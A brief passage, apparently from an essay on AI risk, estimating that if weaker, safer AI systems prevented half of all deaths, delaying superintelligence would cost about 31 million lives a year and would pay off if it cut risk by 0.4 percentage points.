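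Waiting would also do less harm if weaker, safer AI systems could provide much of the benefit. If they could prevent half of all deaths in the meantime, about 31 million lives would be lost in a year without superintelligence, and the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.4 percentage points.
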